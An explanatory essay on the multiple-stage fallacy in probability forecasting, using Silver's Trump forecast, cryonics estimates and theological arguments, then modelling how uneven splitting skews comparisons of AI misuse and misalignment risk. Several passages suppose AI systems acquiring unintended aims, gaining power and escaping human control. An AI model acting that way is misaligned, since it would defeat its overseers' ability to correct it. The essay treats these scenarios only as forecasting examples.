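# The multiple-stage fallacy and the uneven splitting of AI risk scenarios

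## What the multiple-stage fallacy is and why it matters for comparing AI risks

The multiple-stage fallacy is an alleged error in estimating probabilities. A forecaster splits an event into many stages that must all happen, gives each stage a moderate probability, multiplies them, and gets a result that is too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, named the error in March 2016, after an election forecast went badly wrong. People have since regularly raised it as an objection in arguments over how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. They still dispute how common the error is, and some doubt that it should be called a fallacy.

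The forecast came from "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an August 2015 article by Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight. It gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital that reworks Yudkowsky's earlier post, lists the stages as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, which rounds to 2%.

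By late March 2016, Trump had come through the first four stages. The remaining two, at 50% each, should have left him with a 25% chance of winning the nomination. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability, put his chance at 75%. He won the nomination.

### What the miss shows

Trump's nomination does not by itself show that the 2% forecast was wrong, because an event given a 2% chance should happen about one time in fifty. It is some evidence for a higher figure, since it was six times as probable on a forecast of 12% as on a forecast of 2%. A proper check would mean counting how many of a large set of 2% forecasts came true. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver made much the same point in his May 2016 post-mortem, but still called his early forecasts overconfident and wrote, "We didn't just get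 unlucky." Even Arbital concedes that a low starting figure may have been reasonable.

The stronger criticism of Silver's article doesn't depend on the outcome. The article implied that even if Trump survived the first four stages, he would have at most a 50% chance at each of the remaining two, and so at most a 25% chance of surviving both. Once he had survived four stages, traders put his chances three times as high.

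If the first four stages stay at 50% each and the market's 75% replaces the last two combined, the product rises only from 1.6% to 4.7%, so Trump would still have been a long shot. If the first four stages deserved about 40% each, the product would be about 2%, the same as the original forecast. The case therefore points to a fault in the last two figures but leaves open whether the total was far off.

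The 75% also needs some care, because it fits most of March but not the end of the month. PredictWise, a site that combines prices from several markets, had Trump in the 70s until then, according to HuffPost. On the market PredictIt, his chances fell from 67% to 44% in the week to 1 April, as Athavaley (2016) reported for Reuters in *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops*. All of these numbers are above 25%, but 44% against 25% is a much weaker example than 75% against 25%. A market price is also only a benchmark, since traders can be wrong.

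It is also unclear whether the stages produced the 2%. Silver gave the same figure on a podcast of 5 August 2015. Gizmodo notes that his colleague Harry Enten put Trump at "negative 10 per cent" on the same podcast, so the group does not seem to have been working through a calculation. Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that Silver later said he had used no statistical model and had turned "subjective odds" into percentages. By early January 2016, Silver put Trump's chances at 12 or 13%. He was no longer following his own scheme, which would have given about 6% even with the first two stages counted as passed.

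Sam Wang, who runs the Princeton Election Consortium, instead blames motivated reasoning. In *Did data journalism lose* (2016), he argues that Silver's team disliked Trump, committed early to the view that he would fail, and then backed away from it slowly and grudgingly. Silver's post-mortem suggested 10 to 12% as a better starting figure, but in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016), Wang doubted that anyone would be reading about this revision had Trump lost. If Wang is right, the six stages served to justify a hunch, and the founding example of the multiple-stage fallacy provides little evidence about the effects of multiplying stages.

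### Stages, routes and the chain rule

A stage here means one condition in a chain of conditions that together lead to the outcome. Its conditional probability is its probability given that all the earlier stages have happened. The chain rule is the theorem that ties these together. For three stages A, B and C, with the bar read as "given",

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The chain rule holds for any number of stages, and nobody in this dispute denies it. Any error must therefore be in the probabilities people multiply or in the claim that every stage is required, rather than in the multiplication.

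Suppose a commuter needs two trains to get to work on time, and each train is punctual on 60% of days. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.6 gives 36%. But the same storms and signal failures delay both trains, so on days when the first is punctual, the second is punctual 90% of the time. The chain rule gives 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. If a bus also gets her there in time on a quarter of the days when the trains don't, her chance becomes 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.25, or about 65%.

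Treating the journey as two trains is a conjunctive split, a division into stages that must all go well. Treating it as a choice of trains or bus is a disjunctive split, a division into alternative routes, any one of which is enough. Each stage added to a conjunctive split multiplies the estimate by another number below one, while each route added to a disjunctive split can only raise the total. The commuter could also make a direct estimate, a single probability for the whole outcome, by ignoring the timetable and recalling that she arrives on time about two days in three.

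The gap between 36% and 54% is modest because there are only two trains. With a long list, it can be enormous. The blogger mattsonepoint, in *conditional probability*, discusses a commentator who listed twelve hurdles between a Democratic candidate and the White House in January 2029, gave the candidate a 50% chance of clearing each, and concluded that the odds were no better than one in a thousand. (Twelve halves multiply to one in 4,096.) But nearly all of the hurdles depend on public opinion and political norms. A candidate who had cleared eleven of them, including having a hostile Senate certify the result, would almost certainly clear the twelfth, the swearing-in. In the extreme case where a single underlying fact settles all twelve, the chance of clearing them all is 50%.

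### The charge, and a defence

The first of Yudkowsky's three criticisms is a failure to update on earlier stages. He suspects that Silver judged the delegate race by imagining the Trump of August 2015 in it, rather than a Trump who had just beaten most of the field. Knowing the chain rule does not prevent this mistake. Yudkowsky thinks that people who only imagine a surprise revise their views much less than people who watch it happen. Silver's conduct in December 2015 partly fits this description. According to a second Business Insider piece, he added a note to his article while Trump was still ahead, saying that the most difficult hurdles were yet to come.

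Besides Silver, Yudkowsky criticized a blog post in which Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them, and Kaufman had listed about thirty things that could go wrong. A commenter under Yudkowsky's text used Kaufman's estimate to show why updating is so hard. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a customer would get frozen properly and stay frozen. If that did happen, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having grown into a large and successful industry. Somebody would then also be more likely to develop the revival technology, so most of the later risks should shrink. To update properly, Kaufman would have had to rethink each of some thirty numbers in light of all the earlier ones.

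The second part of the charge is that people are reluctant to give high probabilities. This is a case of what this report calls the pull toward the middle, the tendency to give probabilities nearer to one half than the evidence warrants. Yudkowsky points out that for Trump to have a 74% chance with two stages left, those stages must have had probabilities of something like 90% and 80%. People who have read that events called 90% certain tend to happen less often than that will hesitate to give such high numbers. But someone who never goes above 80% can reach any low answer by adding stages, and a motivated sceptic has good reason to add them. One commenter objected that people are far more often overconfident than underconfident, but the same forecast can be both, because overly cautious probabilities at each stage multiply to an extreme final probability.

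Lastly, forecasters ignore routes that skip a stage. Yudkowsky thought this had played no critical part in Silver's forecast. The Arbital version revises this judgment, noting that Trump gathered so many delegates that there was no convention fight, so the sixth stage was never needed. Prediction markets had also allowed for the opposite route, in which Trump won the nomination without a first-ballot majority. In early April, after he lost the Wisconsin primary, PredictWise gave him a 50% chance of the nomination. Good Authority's *Here's what prediction markets think about the Wisconsin results* (2016) breaks this into a 25% chance of winning on the first ballot and a 75% chance of a second ballot, with a 30% chance of winning if it came to that. The second route adds about 23 points, so a forecaster who treated a first-ballot majority as a required stage would have left out nearly half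 of Trump's chances.

Kaufman replied soon after he was criticised, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* on his blog jefftk (2016). He wrote that his probabilities had been conditional all along and that he had stated this in a footnote. He had left out alternative routes because he saw only one that mattered; he put physical revival without scanning the brain at under 0.1%. The pull toward the middle had affected his first version, in which the many "other" categories alone gave a 75% chance of failure, but he had since fixed this. He denied being a motivated sceptic, saying he had set the probability at which he would sign up before he built the model. He conceded that the difficulty of updating far enough was a real downside and a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

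Kaufman also defended the method in general. Someone asked about something large and uncertain has little to go on, and listing the stages makes them think about each one. It also helps against the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do. His best example is the conversion funnel, in which a business estimates what share of people will complete a series of steps that ends in, for example, a purchase. He says that estimates built from the steps do much better there than a guess at the overall rate. This is a fair point, but a business can count how many people pass each step and correct its estimates, which a forecaster of a one-off event cannot do. Kaufman's other objection is stronger. Yudkowsky had offered only two examples, which is too few to show whether a method tends to help or hurt.

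A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" leaves unclear whether the fallacy is breaking an event into stages or making particular mistakes while doing so. All three mistakes can be corrected. Forecasters can condition each stage on the earlier ones, assign high probabilities where the evidence supports them, and add the missing routes to the outcome. Yudkowsky still advises against the whole style of reasoning, but that advice follows only if people who know these remedies fail to apply them well enough and would do better without stages. Settling this requires evidence about how people behave, which probability theory cannot provide.

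### Misalignment and misuse

The multiple-stage fallacy matters more when someone compares two risks. Writers on AI catastrophe often distinguish misalignment, in which AI systems cause the catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend, from misuse, in which people cause it by using AI systems to do deliberate harm, such as building a biological weapon. Governments and funders with limited money want to know which is more likely.

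A misalignment scenario is easy to split into many stages. Companies have to build sufficiently capable systems, the systems have to acquire the wrong aims and gain power, and people have to fail to stop them. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI uses six such premises. Misuse can also be split into many stages. A biological attack needs a group with the motive, access to a capable model, help from that model that the group could not get elsewhere, success in the laboratory, and a release that defeats the public-health response. But an analyst might judge misuse in only one or two stages, or estimate its probability directly, because it seems simpler when everyone already knows that some people want to do harm.

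The granularity of an estimate is the number of stages or routes judged separately. Asymmetric decomposition means splitting one of two compared scenarios more finely than the other. If analysts judge misalignment in six stages and misuse in one or two, part of the gap between their estimates may come from this difference in granularity. Someone inclined to assign 70% to every stage would get 12% after six stages and 49% after two, whatever the facts about AI.

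The format could distort either the misalignment figure or the misuse figure, depending on who is right about stages. On Yudkowsky's view, the six-stage figure for misalignment is too low. On Kaufman's view, working through the stages exposes obstacles that a quick judgement misses. The misuse figure may then be the unreliable one, because nobody has yet asked what would have to go right for the attackers.

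## When multiplying stages gives too low an answer

The chain rule is exact, so a forecaster with consistent probabilities gets the same total however many stages she splits an outcome into. If she gives an outcome a 20% chance and splits it into two equally likely stages, each must get a probability of about 45%, conditional on the stages before it. With six equal stages each must get about 76%, with twelve 87%, and with twenty-four 94%. Someone who gives every stage 70% regardless of how many there are will get different probabilities for the same event depending on how she splits it.

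Small errors compound when they are all in the same direction. A forecaster who sets each of six stages 10% below its correct value gets about half the correct total. Each of the three faults Yudkowsky alleges is a reason to expect errors in the same direction, but only under certain conditions.

### Failing to update on earlier stages

One stage can be evidence about another even when neither affects the other. Suppose a scenario has six stages and there are two equally likely worlds, an easy one where each stage has a 90% chance of happening and a hard one where each has a 30% chance. Within each world, the stages are independent. A forecaster who doesn't know which world she is in gives the first stage a 60% chance, the average of 90% and 30%.

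The first stage is three times as likely in the easy world, so if it happens, her odds on that world go from 1:1 to 3:1. The chance of the second stage is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 75%. Each further success triples the odds again.

| Stage | Chance of the easy world, given the earlier stages | Correct conditional probability | Running product | Running product at 60% throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
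| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 88% | 33.2% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 89% | 29.6% | 7.8% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 90% | 26.6% | 4.7% |

The correct total is 26.6%. A forecaster who uses 60% for every stage gets 4.7%, which is nearly six times too low. With twelve stages, the correct total would be 14% and the forecaster would get 0.2%. A quicker way to get the right answer is to calculate the total in each world and average the two. The total is 53% in the easy world and less than 0.1% in the hard world, so almost all of the 26.6% comes from the possibility that the world is easy.

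A forecaster who conditions only partway still gets too low an answer. If she moves halfway from 60% to the correct figure at each stage, her total is 12%, less than half of what it should be. Max Harms, who works on AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this complaint about forecasters who say they are conditioning on the earlier stages and assume that is enough. He especially objects to giving a late stage a generic, reasonable-sounding figure. He points out that to survive superintelligent AI for a century, humanity has to survive every year. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might think 99% a fair figure for that year. But multiplying 99% across a hundred years gives a 37% chance of survival, and so a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

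In this example the error makes the catastrophe look more likely, because the stages are steps toward survival. If the 1% yearly risk is an average of two equally likely worlds, with yearly risks of 0.1% and 1.9%, the chance of surviving the century is 53%.

Kaufman gives an example of more careful conditioning. One risk on his cryonics list was that simulating a revived person on a computer would be too expensive. He did not rate this as very likely, because a society that had got that far would very probably have cheap and powerful computers.

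The correct conditional probability can also be lower than the unconditional one. A student with one free evening might have a 50% chance of finishing each of two essays, but only a 20% chance of finishing the second if she has finished the first. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives 25% when the answer is 10%. How people got through the earlier stages can also matter. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of this dispute takes place, imagines AI developers who notice a problem and fix it, then do the same with a second and a third. Their record should make observers less confident that they will prevent a fourth problem, since they have only fixed problems after they occurred. Ignoring earlier successes therefore makes the total too low only when success at one stage makes success at the others more likely on balance.

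### The pull toward the middle

People who expect a catastrophe from AI can also be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. In a fictional dialogue on LessWrong, the pessimist Doomimir argues that perhaps two dozen things will change once AI systems become stronger than humans, and that people cannot solve all the resulting problems at the first attempt. Simplicia asks whether he is committing the fallacy. Suppose a claim deserves a probability of 90%, and someone splits it into 24 stages. Giving each stage 95% sounds confident, but the product is 29%. Each stage needs about 99.6% for the product to be 90%.

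A person who gives each stage a 95% chance of success when the right figure is 99.6% overstates the risk of failure at each stage more than tenfold, as 5% instead of 0.4%. The two success rates look close, and few people have any intuition for probabilities in this range.

The 95% figures can also come from failing to condition each stage on the earlier ones. A claim with a 90% chance can consist of 24 stages that each have a 95% chance when judged separately. The first stage should then get 95%, but the other 23 should get about 99.8% each, given that the earlier stages have happened. A reluctance to give high numbers can produce exactly the same estimate, so a reader can't identify the cause from the figures alone.

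Simplicia compares Doomimir's argument with a case against image generators. Someone could have listed everything such a system has to get right, from hands to birds to pleasing colours, and multiplied the probabilities to get almost no chance of success. But the problems weren't independent, and image generators exist. A commenter replied that nobody got image generation right at the first attempt. The early systems made bizarre pictures, and developers could improve them gradually because a bad picture does little harm. This is a good objection to the comparison, since Doomimir worries that there will be no second attempt, but it doesn't justify treating the two dozen problems as independent.

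The pull toward the middle can also make a total too high. If six stages each have a 20% chance and a forecaster gives each 30%, the total is eleven times too large. When the stages are equally likely, the pull lowers the total only if the correct answer is above the total from giving every stage 50%, which is 1.6% for six stages. If the correct probability of Trump's nomination in August 2015 was 2%, the average stage had a probability of about 52%, so Silver's 50% figures were nearly right and the pull made his total only slightly too low. For 24 stages, the threshold is about one in 17 million. Almost any outcome worth discussing is more likely than that, so the more stages someone splits it into, the more reliably the pull makes it look too unlikely.

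Philosophers of religion had a version of this argument long before Yudkowsky named the fallacy. In a 2000 book, Alvin Plantinga examined the historical case for Christian doctrine as a chain of six claims, from the existence of God to a church that God preserves from error. He gave the claims conditional probabilities of around 0.8 or 0.9, which he considered generous, and got a product of 0.35. He called this the problem of "dwindling probabilities".

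Richard Swinburne, whose work Plantinga was criticizing, replied in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, taken from a 2004 paper, that the same objection would apply to any long argument in history or science. Suppose someone randomly samples 90 widgets out of 100 and finds that all are red. Swinburne thinks 0.9 is a reasonable probability that all 100 are red. But this claim has ten stages, one for each unseen widget, and each stage needs a conditional probability of almost 99%. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting the next item after a run of identical ones, gives a similar result. The probabilities run from 91/92 for the first unseen widget to 100/101 for the last, and multiply to 90.1%.

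So the evidence sometimes warrants very high conditional probabilities. Whether it does in a given chain depends on how alike the stages are, and it is not obvious that claims about God and history are alike in the way widgets are. Swinburne makes a similar concession about the chance that every statement on a page of a history book is true. It depends on the evidence and on how well the statements fit together, and he thinks "No worthwhile general point can be made."

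### Stages that can be skipped

Even with perfect conditional probabilities, the product is only the probability that all the stages occur, which makes it a lower bound for the outcome:

P(outcome) = P(outcome by way of all the stages) + P(outcome by any other route).

Plantinga knew this, since, as Swinburne notes, he wrote that the probability of Christian doctrine was "equal to or greater than" his product, but he did nothing further with the point. Swinburne describes a route that skips two of the stages, in which God endorsed the teaching of the church even though it was not a sensible extrapolation from what Jesus taught. He grants that this route may not be very probable, but its probability still has to be added to the total. The widget example has no such extra routes, because every stage is part of the conclusion. For instance, the hundred widgets can't all be red unless the 91st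 is.

The size of the omission depends on how often the outcome, when it happens, passes through all the listed stages. If it does so 80% of the time, the correct probability is the product divided by 0.8. The product is too low by half only if at least one stage is skipped in half of the cases where the outcome happens. The betting prices after the Wisconsin primary implied an omission of about that size.

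Longer lists are more prone to this error. Suppose there are six stages, and each is unnecessary in one in ten of the cases where the outcome happens, independently of the others. The outcome then comes about through all six stages in only 53% of those cases, so the product is just over half the correct probability, even though each stage looked close to essential.

Swinburne's other reply to Plantinga was that new evidence can raise the probability of a whole chain of claims, although adding a claim never can when the evidence is fixed. For example, a detective may think there is a 50% chance that a suspect was in town, then find camera footage that makes it 80% likely that he was in town and robbed the museum. According to a question-and-answer page from Biola University, Plantinga accepted a similar analysis by the philosopher Timothy McGrew and said he had objected only to how Swinburne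 first set out his argument.

A forecaster therefore has to judge every stage on the same evidence. If she makes a rough guess for the first stage and then researches the fourth in depth, her findings may also bear on the first, and she then has to revise that guess. If the findings make the first stage more likely and she leaves her guess unchanged, her final probability will be too low.

### Which fault matters most

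AronT, a LessWrong contributor, argues in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) that people worry too much about skipped stages and too little about updating. AronT is 75% confident that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers, but the case is theoretical, since AronT reports having seen no good evidence of this from actual forecasts.

AronT's discussion of skipped stages starts with the number of possible combinations, which grows exponentially with the number of premises. Five true-or-false premises give 32 combinations, and a full calculation would have to cover them all. But many combinations can together have little probability. AronT thinks that in most real examples the premises are very likely given the outcome, and that this is broadly true of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. AronT makes an exception for the premise that AI systems are hard to align, because people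 could also lose control to a large network of individually aligned systems. This view may well be right about Carlsmith's premises, but it is weaker as a general claim, because the Wisconsin prices are a counterexample from the case that gave the fallacy its name.

According to the argument about updating, people use a few general beliefs to judge many stages. Someone who thinks that society stands up well to bad incentives, for example, will doubt both that companies will build dangerous AI and that they will deploy it carelessly. When this person supposes that companies did build it, they change their mind about that one fact but keep the general belief, which then lowers their estimate for the next stage too. AronT also cites correlations between the stage estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers, but advises readers to put almost no trust in those correlations.

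The second part concerns disagreement. People usually estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe because somebody else thinks it is high. If a sceptic makes the estimate and the early stages then happen, the other person was right about them, so the sceptic has a reason to trust that person about the later stages too. But the sceptic finds it hard to defer to reasoning they can't reproduce. AronT compares this to a trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if they have found no flaw in their own analysis.

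The two-worlds example also applies here if we replace the worlds with two people's opinions. Suppose a sceptic would give each of six stages 30%, a rival would give each 90%, and the sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that the rival is right. The weighted average of their estimates for the first stage is 33%, and multiplying six stages at 33% gives 0.13%. The correct total is 2.7%, about twenty times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the small chance that the rival is right. After three successes, the sceptic should already think the rival is more likely right than wrong. The size of this effect in practice depends on the 5%, which can't be derived from a theorem.

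AronT adds a mathematical result about logical inductors, which *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) defines. A logical inductor is an idealized reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has proofs of them. The definition treats these probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. A reasoner that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would fail, because a trader could buy a share every day and eventually gain 50 cents on each.

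AronT's proof combines two of the paper's theorems. One covers any endless list of provable statements that a fast program can write out. A logical inductor eventually gives each new statement on the list a probability near 1, often long before anyone could finish the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. By the other theorem, a logical inductor that takes the statements on a list as given is still a logical inductor, for a theory that has them as extra axioms. Each statement is then trivially provable, so if ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on are the statements and Pₙ is the reasoner's probability on day n,

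Pₙ(ψₙ₊₁ | ψ₁ and ψ₂ and … and ψₙ) → 1 as n grows.

However unlikely each prediction seemed on its own, a reasoner that conditions on enough of them becomes almost certain of the next.

This result puts very little constraint on a chain of six stages, because it describes what happens in the limit, and the paper warns that reaching the limit may take a very long time. Someone could ruin all of a logical inductor's beliefs on the 23rd day and the inductor would still meet the definition, so any six conditional probabilities are compatible with the theorem. On a given day the reasoner may also violate the chain rule. In the paper's example, a reasoner gives two statements together a probability of 12% and one of them alone 1%. Dividing the first by the second gives a conditional probability of 1,200%, which the definition caps at 100%.

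Another theorem in *Logical Induction* bears more directly on the complaint that enough stages can push anything down to zero. The usual axioms of set theory form an infinite list. A reasoner who gave each axiom a 50% chance and treated them as independent would give the whole list a probability of zero. A logical inductor avoids this, because for any consistent list that a program can write out, the limiting probability of the whole list is at least some fixed number above zero. That number may be extremely small, so the theorem doesn't help in choosing between 5% and 25%.

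### The "fallacy fallacy" and a parody

One LessWrong commenter makes a sharper complaint about the fallacy's name, describing a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistake of thinking that the chain rule is false. The commenter accepts that the underlying faults are real, but complains that readers have picked up the label without learning what those faults are. These readers dismiss an estimate because it has stages, and never say which number is wrong or which route is missing. The complaint is fair, because a forecaster can check a claim that her third figure should be 90% rather than 60%, but if she hears only that she has used too many stages, she can do nothing except give up the method.

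A comment under AronT's post criticizes multiple-stage arguments by making one. It reads like a parody, though the writer may not have meant it as one. The commenter argues that anyone who multiplies six stages to get a tiny number has almost certainly underestimated the true odds. A good forecaster has a 90% chance of not setting the first stage too low, but later stages are harder to judge, so the chances for the rest are 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50%. Multiplying these gives an 8% chance of setting no stage too low, and so a better than 90% chance that the estimate is badly wrong. But the commenter got the 8% by multiplying six middling probabilities, so if that method can't be trusted, the 8% can't be either.

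It also assumes that an accurate estimate can't include an underestimate at any stage, when a figure that is too high at one stage can offset one that is too low at another. Suppose the correct figure for each of six stages is 70%, so the correct total is 11.8%, and forecasters give each stage either 60% or 80%, independently and with equal chance. Only one forecaster in 64 avoids every underestimate. About a third finish clearly above the correct total, about a third clearly below, and the rest at 11.1%, which is almost exactly right. The average across all forecasters is 11.8%. Random errors of this kind make individual estimates unreliable but don't make them too low on average.

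## How uneven splitting distorts a comparison, and what could correct it

A pull toward the middle can distort a comparison more than a single estimate, because it can push one figure up and the other down. In the invented example below, every stage is necessary and the judge conditions each one correctly on the earlier ones, so only the pull distorts her numbers.

### Two equal risks

Misuse and misalignment each have a true probability of 10%. To model the pull, take the odds of a stage (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) and then the logarithm of those odds. A 50% chance has log-odds of zero, higher chances have positive log-odds and lower chances have negative ones. The judge multiplies the log-odds of every stage by 0.7, which brings them closer to zero. For a stage with true probability q, she reports

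q^0.7 / (q^0.7 + (1 − q)^0.7).

If she estimates a 10% risk directly, she reports 17.7%. Now suppose misuse and misalignment each have a true risk of 10%, and she splits misuse into two equally likely stages and misalignment into six. Each misuse stage has a true probability of 31.6%, but she reports 36.8%, which gives a total of 13.6% for misuse. Each misalignment stage has a true probability of 68.1%, but she reports 63.0%, which gives a total of 6.2% for misalignment. Misuse therefore looks 2.2 times as likely as misalignment. If she had estimated misuse directly and still split misalignment into six stages, misuse would look 2.8 times as likely.

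Uneven splitting can also reverse the ranking of two risks. If the actual chance of misalignment were 20%, twice that of misuse, splitting it into six stages would give an estimate of 11.3%, still below the 13.6% estimate for misuse.

The multiplier of 0.7 is an assumption, and the size of the distortion depends on it. The two-stage answer is 1.3 times the six-stage answer with a multiplier of 0.9, and 3.7 times with a multiplier of 0.5. The log-odds form is standard in psychology. Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, argue that it fits distortions of probability across a wide range of perceptual, motor and cognitive tasks, and *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) lists it among the classical models.

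### When a finer split raises the answer

The pull lowers the total from n equal stages only if the true probability p is above 1/2ⁿ, the total from giving every stage 50%. Solved for the number of stages, this means that the answer comes out too high when

n < log₂(1/p)

and too low when n is above log₂(1/p). This threshold is the number of fair coins that would all have to land heads for an event as unlikely as the risk. For a 10% risk it is 3.3, so three stages give slightly too much (10.7%) and four give slightly too little (8.7%).

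| True probability | Threshold, log₂(1/p) | Direct estimate | Two stages | Six stages | Twelve stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 17.7% | 13.6% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 42.2% | 28.9% | 21.0% |

For a 1% risk, six stages give nearly the right answer, while a direct estimate is almost four times too high. For a 50% risk, the direct estimate is exactly right and every split makes the estimate worse. Someone comparing a six-stage estimate with a direct one therefore can't assume that the six-stage estimate is less accurate.

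An analyst can use the threshold without knowing p if the stages are roughly equal, because this kind of pull never moves an estimate across 50%. If the reported figures are above 50%, the true probabilities are too, and the product is too low. If the reported figures are below 50%, the product is too high.

Any distortion that leaves 50% unchanged, raises lower probabilities and lowers higher ones gives the same threshold as the log-odds formula. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) derive such a distortion from random memory errors. They suppose that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases and misread each case with some small probability d. The average estimate for an event with probability q is then q + d − 2dq. If d is 10%, the estimate for a 10% risk is 18% when made directly, 12.5% when made in two stages and 7.2% when made in six. Costello and Watts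 apply their model only to simple probabilities, not conditional ones, so using it for stages goes beyond what they claim.

The threshold depends on the probability toward which people's estimates are pulled. Zhang and Maloney's model is a straight line in log-odds, which can cross the line of accurate judgement somewhere other than 50%. If estimates were pulled toward one third instead, the threshold would be log₃(1/p). For a 10% risk that is 2.1 stages, so even a three-stage estimate would be too low.

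### Splitting into routes

A disjunctive split pushes the total the other way. Suppose there are five independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 2% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Someone who estimates 5% for each route gets 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. This overestimate is the reverse multiple-stage fallacy. Each 5% still sounds cautious, and few people would argue over the difference between 2% and 5% for a single remote possibility.

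The reverse error is the multiple-stage fallacy applied to survival. People survive only if they avoid all five routes to catastrophe, so survival is a chain of five stages. Each stage has a true probability of 98%, but the judge has given each 95%. Reluctance to use numbers close to 100% makes survival look too unlikely here, just as it does with a catastrophe that is split into stages.

In Costello and Watts's model, the estimates for n mutually exclusive routes add up to more than the direct estimate for the whole outcome, on average by (n − 1)d, where d is the chance of misreading each memory. With five routes and a 5% chance of misreading, the excess is 20 percentage points, however likely the routes are. Even an impossible route would add five points to the total. A motivated alarmist can therefore raise an estimate by adding routes, just as a motivated sceptic can lower one by adding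 stages. The alarmist may not even need numbers, and can simply say that the case for a risk is disjunctive and let the audience imagine a large total.

The errors can compound when two risks are compared. The judge with the 0.7 multiplier reports 6.2% for each 2% route, for a five-route total of 27%. If she splits another risk, about as large as the five routes combined, into six stages, she gives it 6%. An analyst who lists the kinds of attack that AI might assist, and then the conditions that misalignment requires, could rate one risk more than four times as high as the other even though the two are roughly equal.

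Purely conjunctive and purely disjunctive models are both simplifications. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Carlsmith's report as an example of a conjunctive model of AI risk. Its disjunctive example is Nate Soares's view that any of several conditions is enough to cause a catastrophe. The page adds that a real disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. In a mixed structure like this, the number of separate judgements doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low, because some of the probabilities are multiplied and others are added.

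### Matching the granularity

The obvious remedy is to split both risks equally finely. An analyst who already has a six-stage estimate can't do this with arithmetic. If she gave each stage 63% and merges the first three by multiplying those figures, she gets 25% for the merged stage. The last three also give 25%, and multiplying the two results gives 6.2%, exactly as before, because the answer still depends on the same six judgements.

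For the merged stage, she has to judge afresh how likely it is that the first three conditions will all hold, without calculating it from the numbers she has already given. In the model she answers 36.8%, and her total rises to 13.6%, the same as for misuse. In practice she may find it hard to forget her earlier figures, so a second judge who hasn't seen them would give a cleaner comparison.

Estimates of two risks can be biased by different amounts even when both risks are split into the same number of stages. Suppose two risks each have a true probability of 10% and six stages. The first risk's stages are all equally likely. The second has five likely stages, at 95% each, and one unlikely stage, at 12.9%. The judge, whose pull is the same for both risks, reports 88.7% for each of the five likely stages and 20.8% for the unlikely one. Her product is 11.4% for the second risk and 6.2% for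 the first, so the second looks nearly twice as likely. The pull raised her figure for the unlikely stage by enough to outweigh the reductions in the other five.

The strength of the pull may also differ between subjects. Someone who knows a lot about laboratories and little about machine learning might hedge more on misalignment than on misuse. If two 10% risks were each split into six equal stages, the estimate would be 8.6% with a multiplier of 0.9 and 4.4% with a multiplier of 0.5. The other faults can differ too, since one list may have more closely related stages or leave out more routes.

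One way to shorten a long list is to drop the stages that are almost certain. After readers discussed his cryonics model, Kaufman removed the steps he thought very likely to succeed, as he explained in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. The illustrative judge reports 96.1% for a stage with a true probability of 99%, so ten such stages multiply to 67% when they should give 90%. If she leaves them out, she treats them as 100%, which is a smaller error. This works only if she is right about which stages are nearly certain, and an analyst who deletes a real obstacle won't get a chance to reconsider it.

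### Giving direct and staged estimates together

A forecaster can also estimate each risk directly and publish that estimate beside the staged one. This is probably the most useful remedy for a comparison, because it needs no agreement on how to count stages. In the model, equal risks get equal direct estimates, and the larger of two risks always gets the larger estimate. But the pull shrinks the ratio between them. Risks of 1% and 10% get direct estimates of 3.9% and 17.7%, so a tenfold difference looks less than fivefold.

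This assumes that the pull is equally strong for both risks. It also assumes that the direct estimates don't miss more obstacles for one risk than for the other, which Kaufman's defence of stages gives some reason to doubt.

The two formats also provide a check on each other. A consistent forecaster gets the same answer both ways, so a gap between 17.7% and 6.2% shows that at least one figure is wrong, but not which one. The true 10% lies between them only because the threshold of 3.3 stages lies between one stage and six. For a 1% risk, the estimates are 3.9% and 1.1%, both too high, and their average would be less accurate than the 1.1% estimate.

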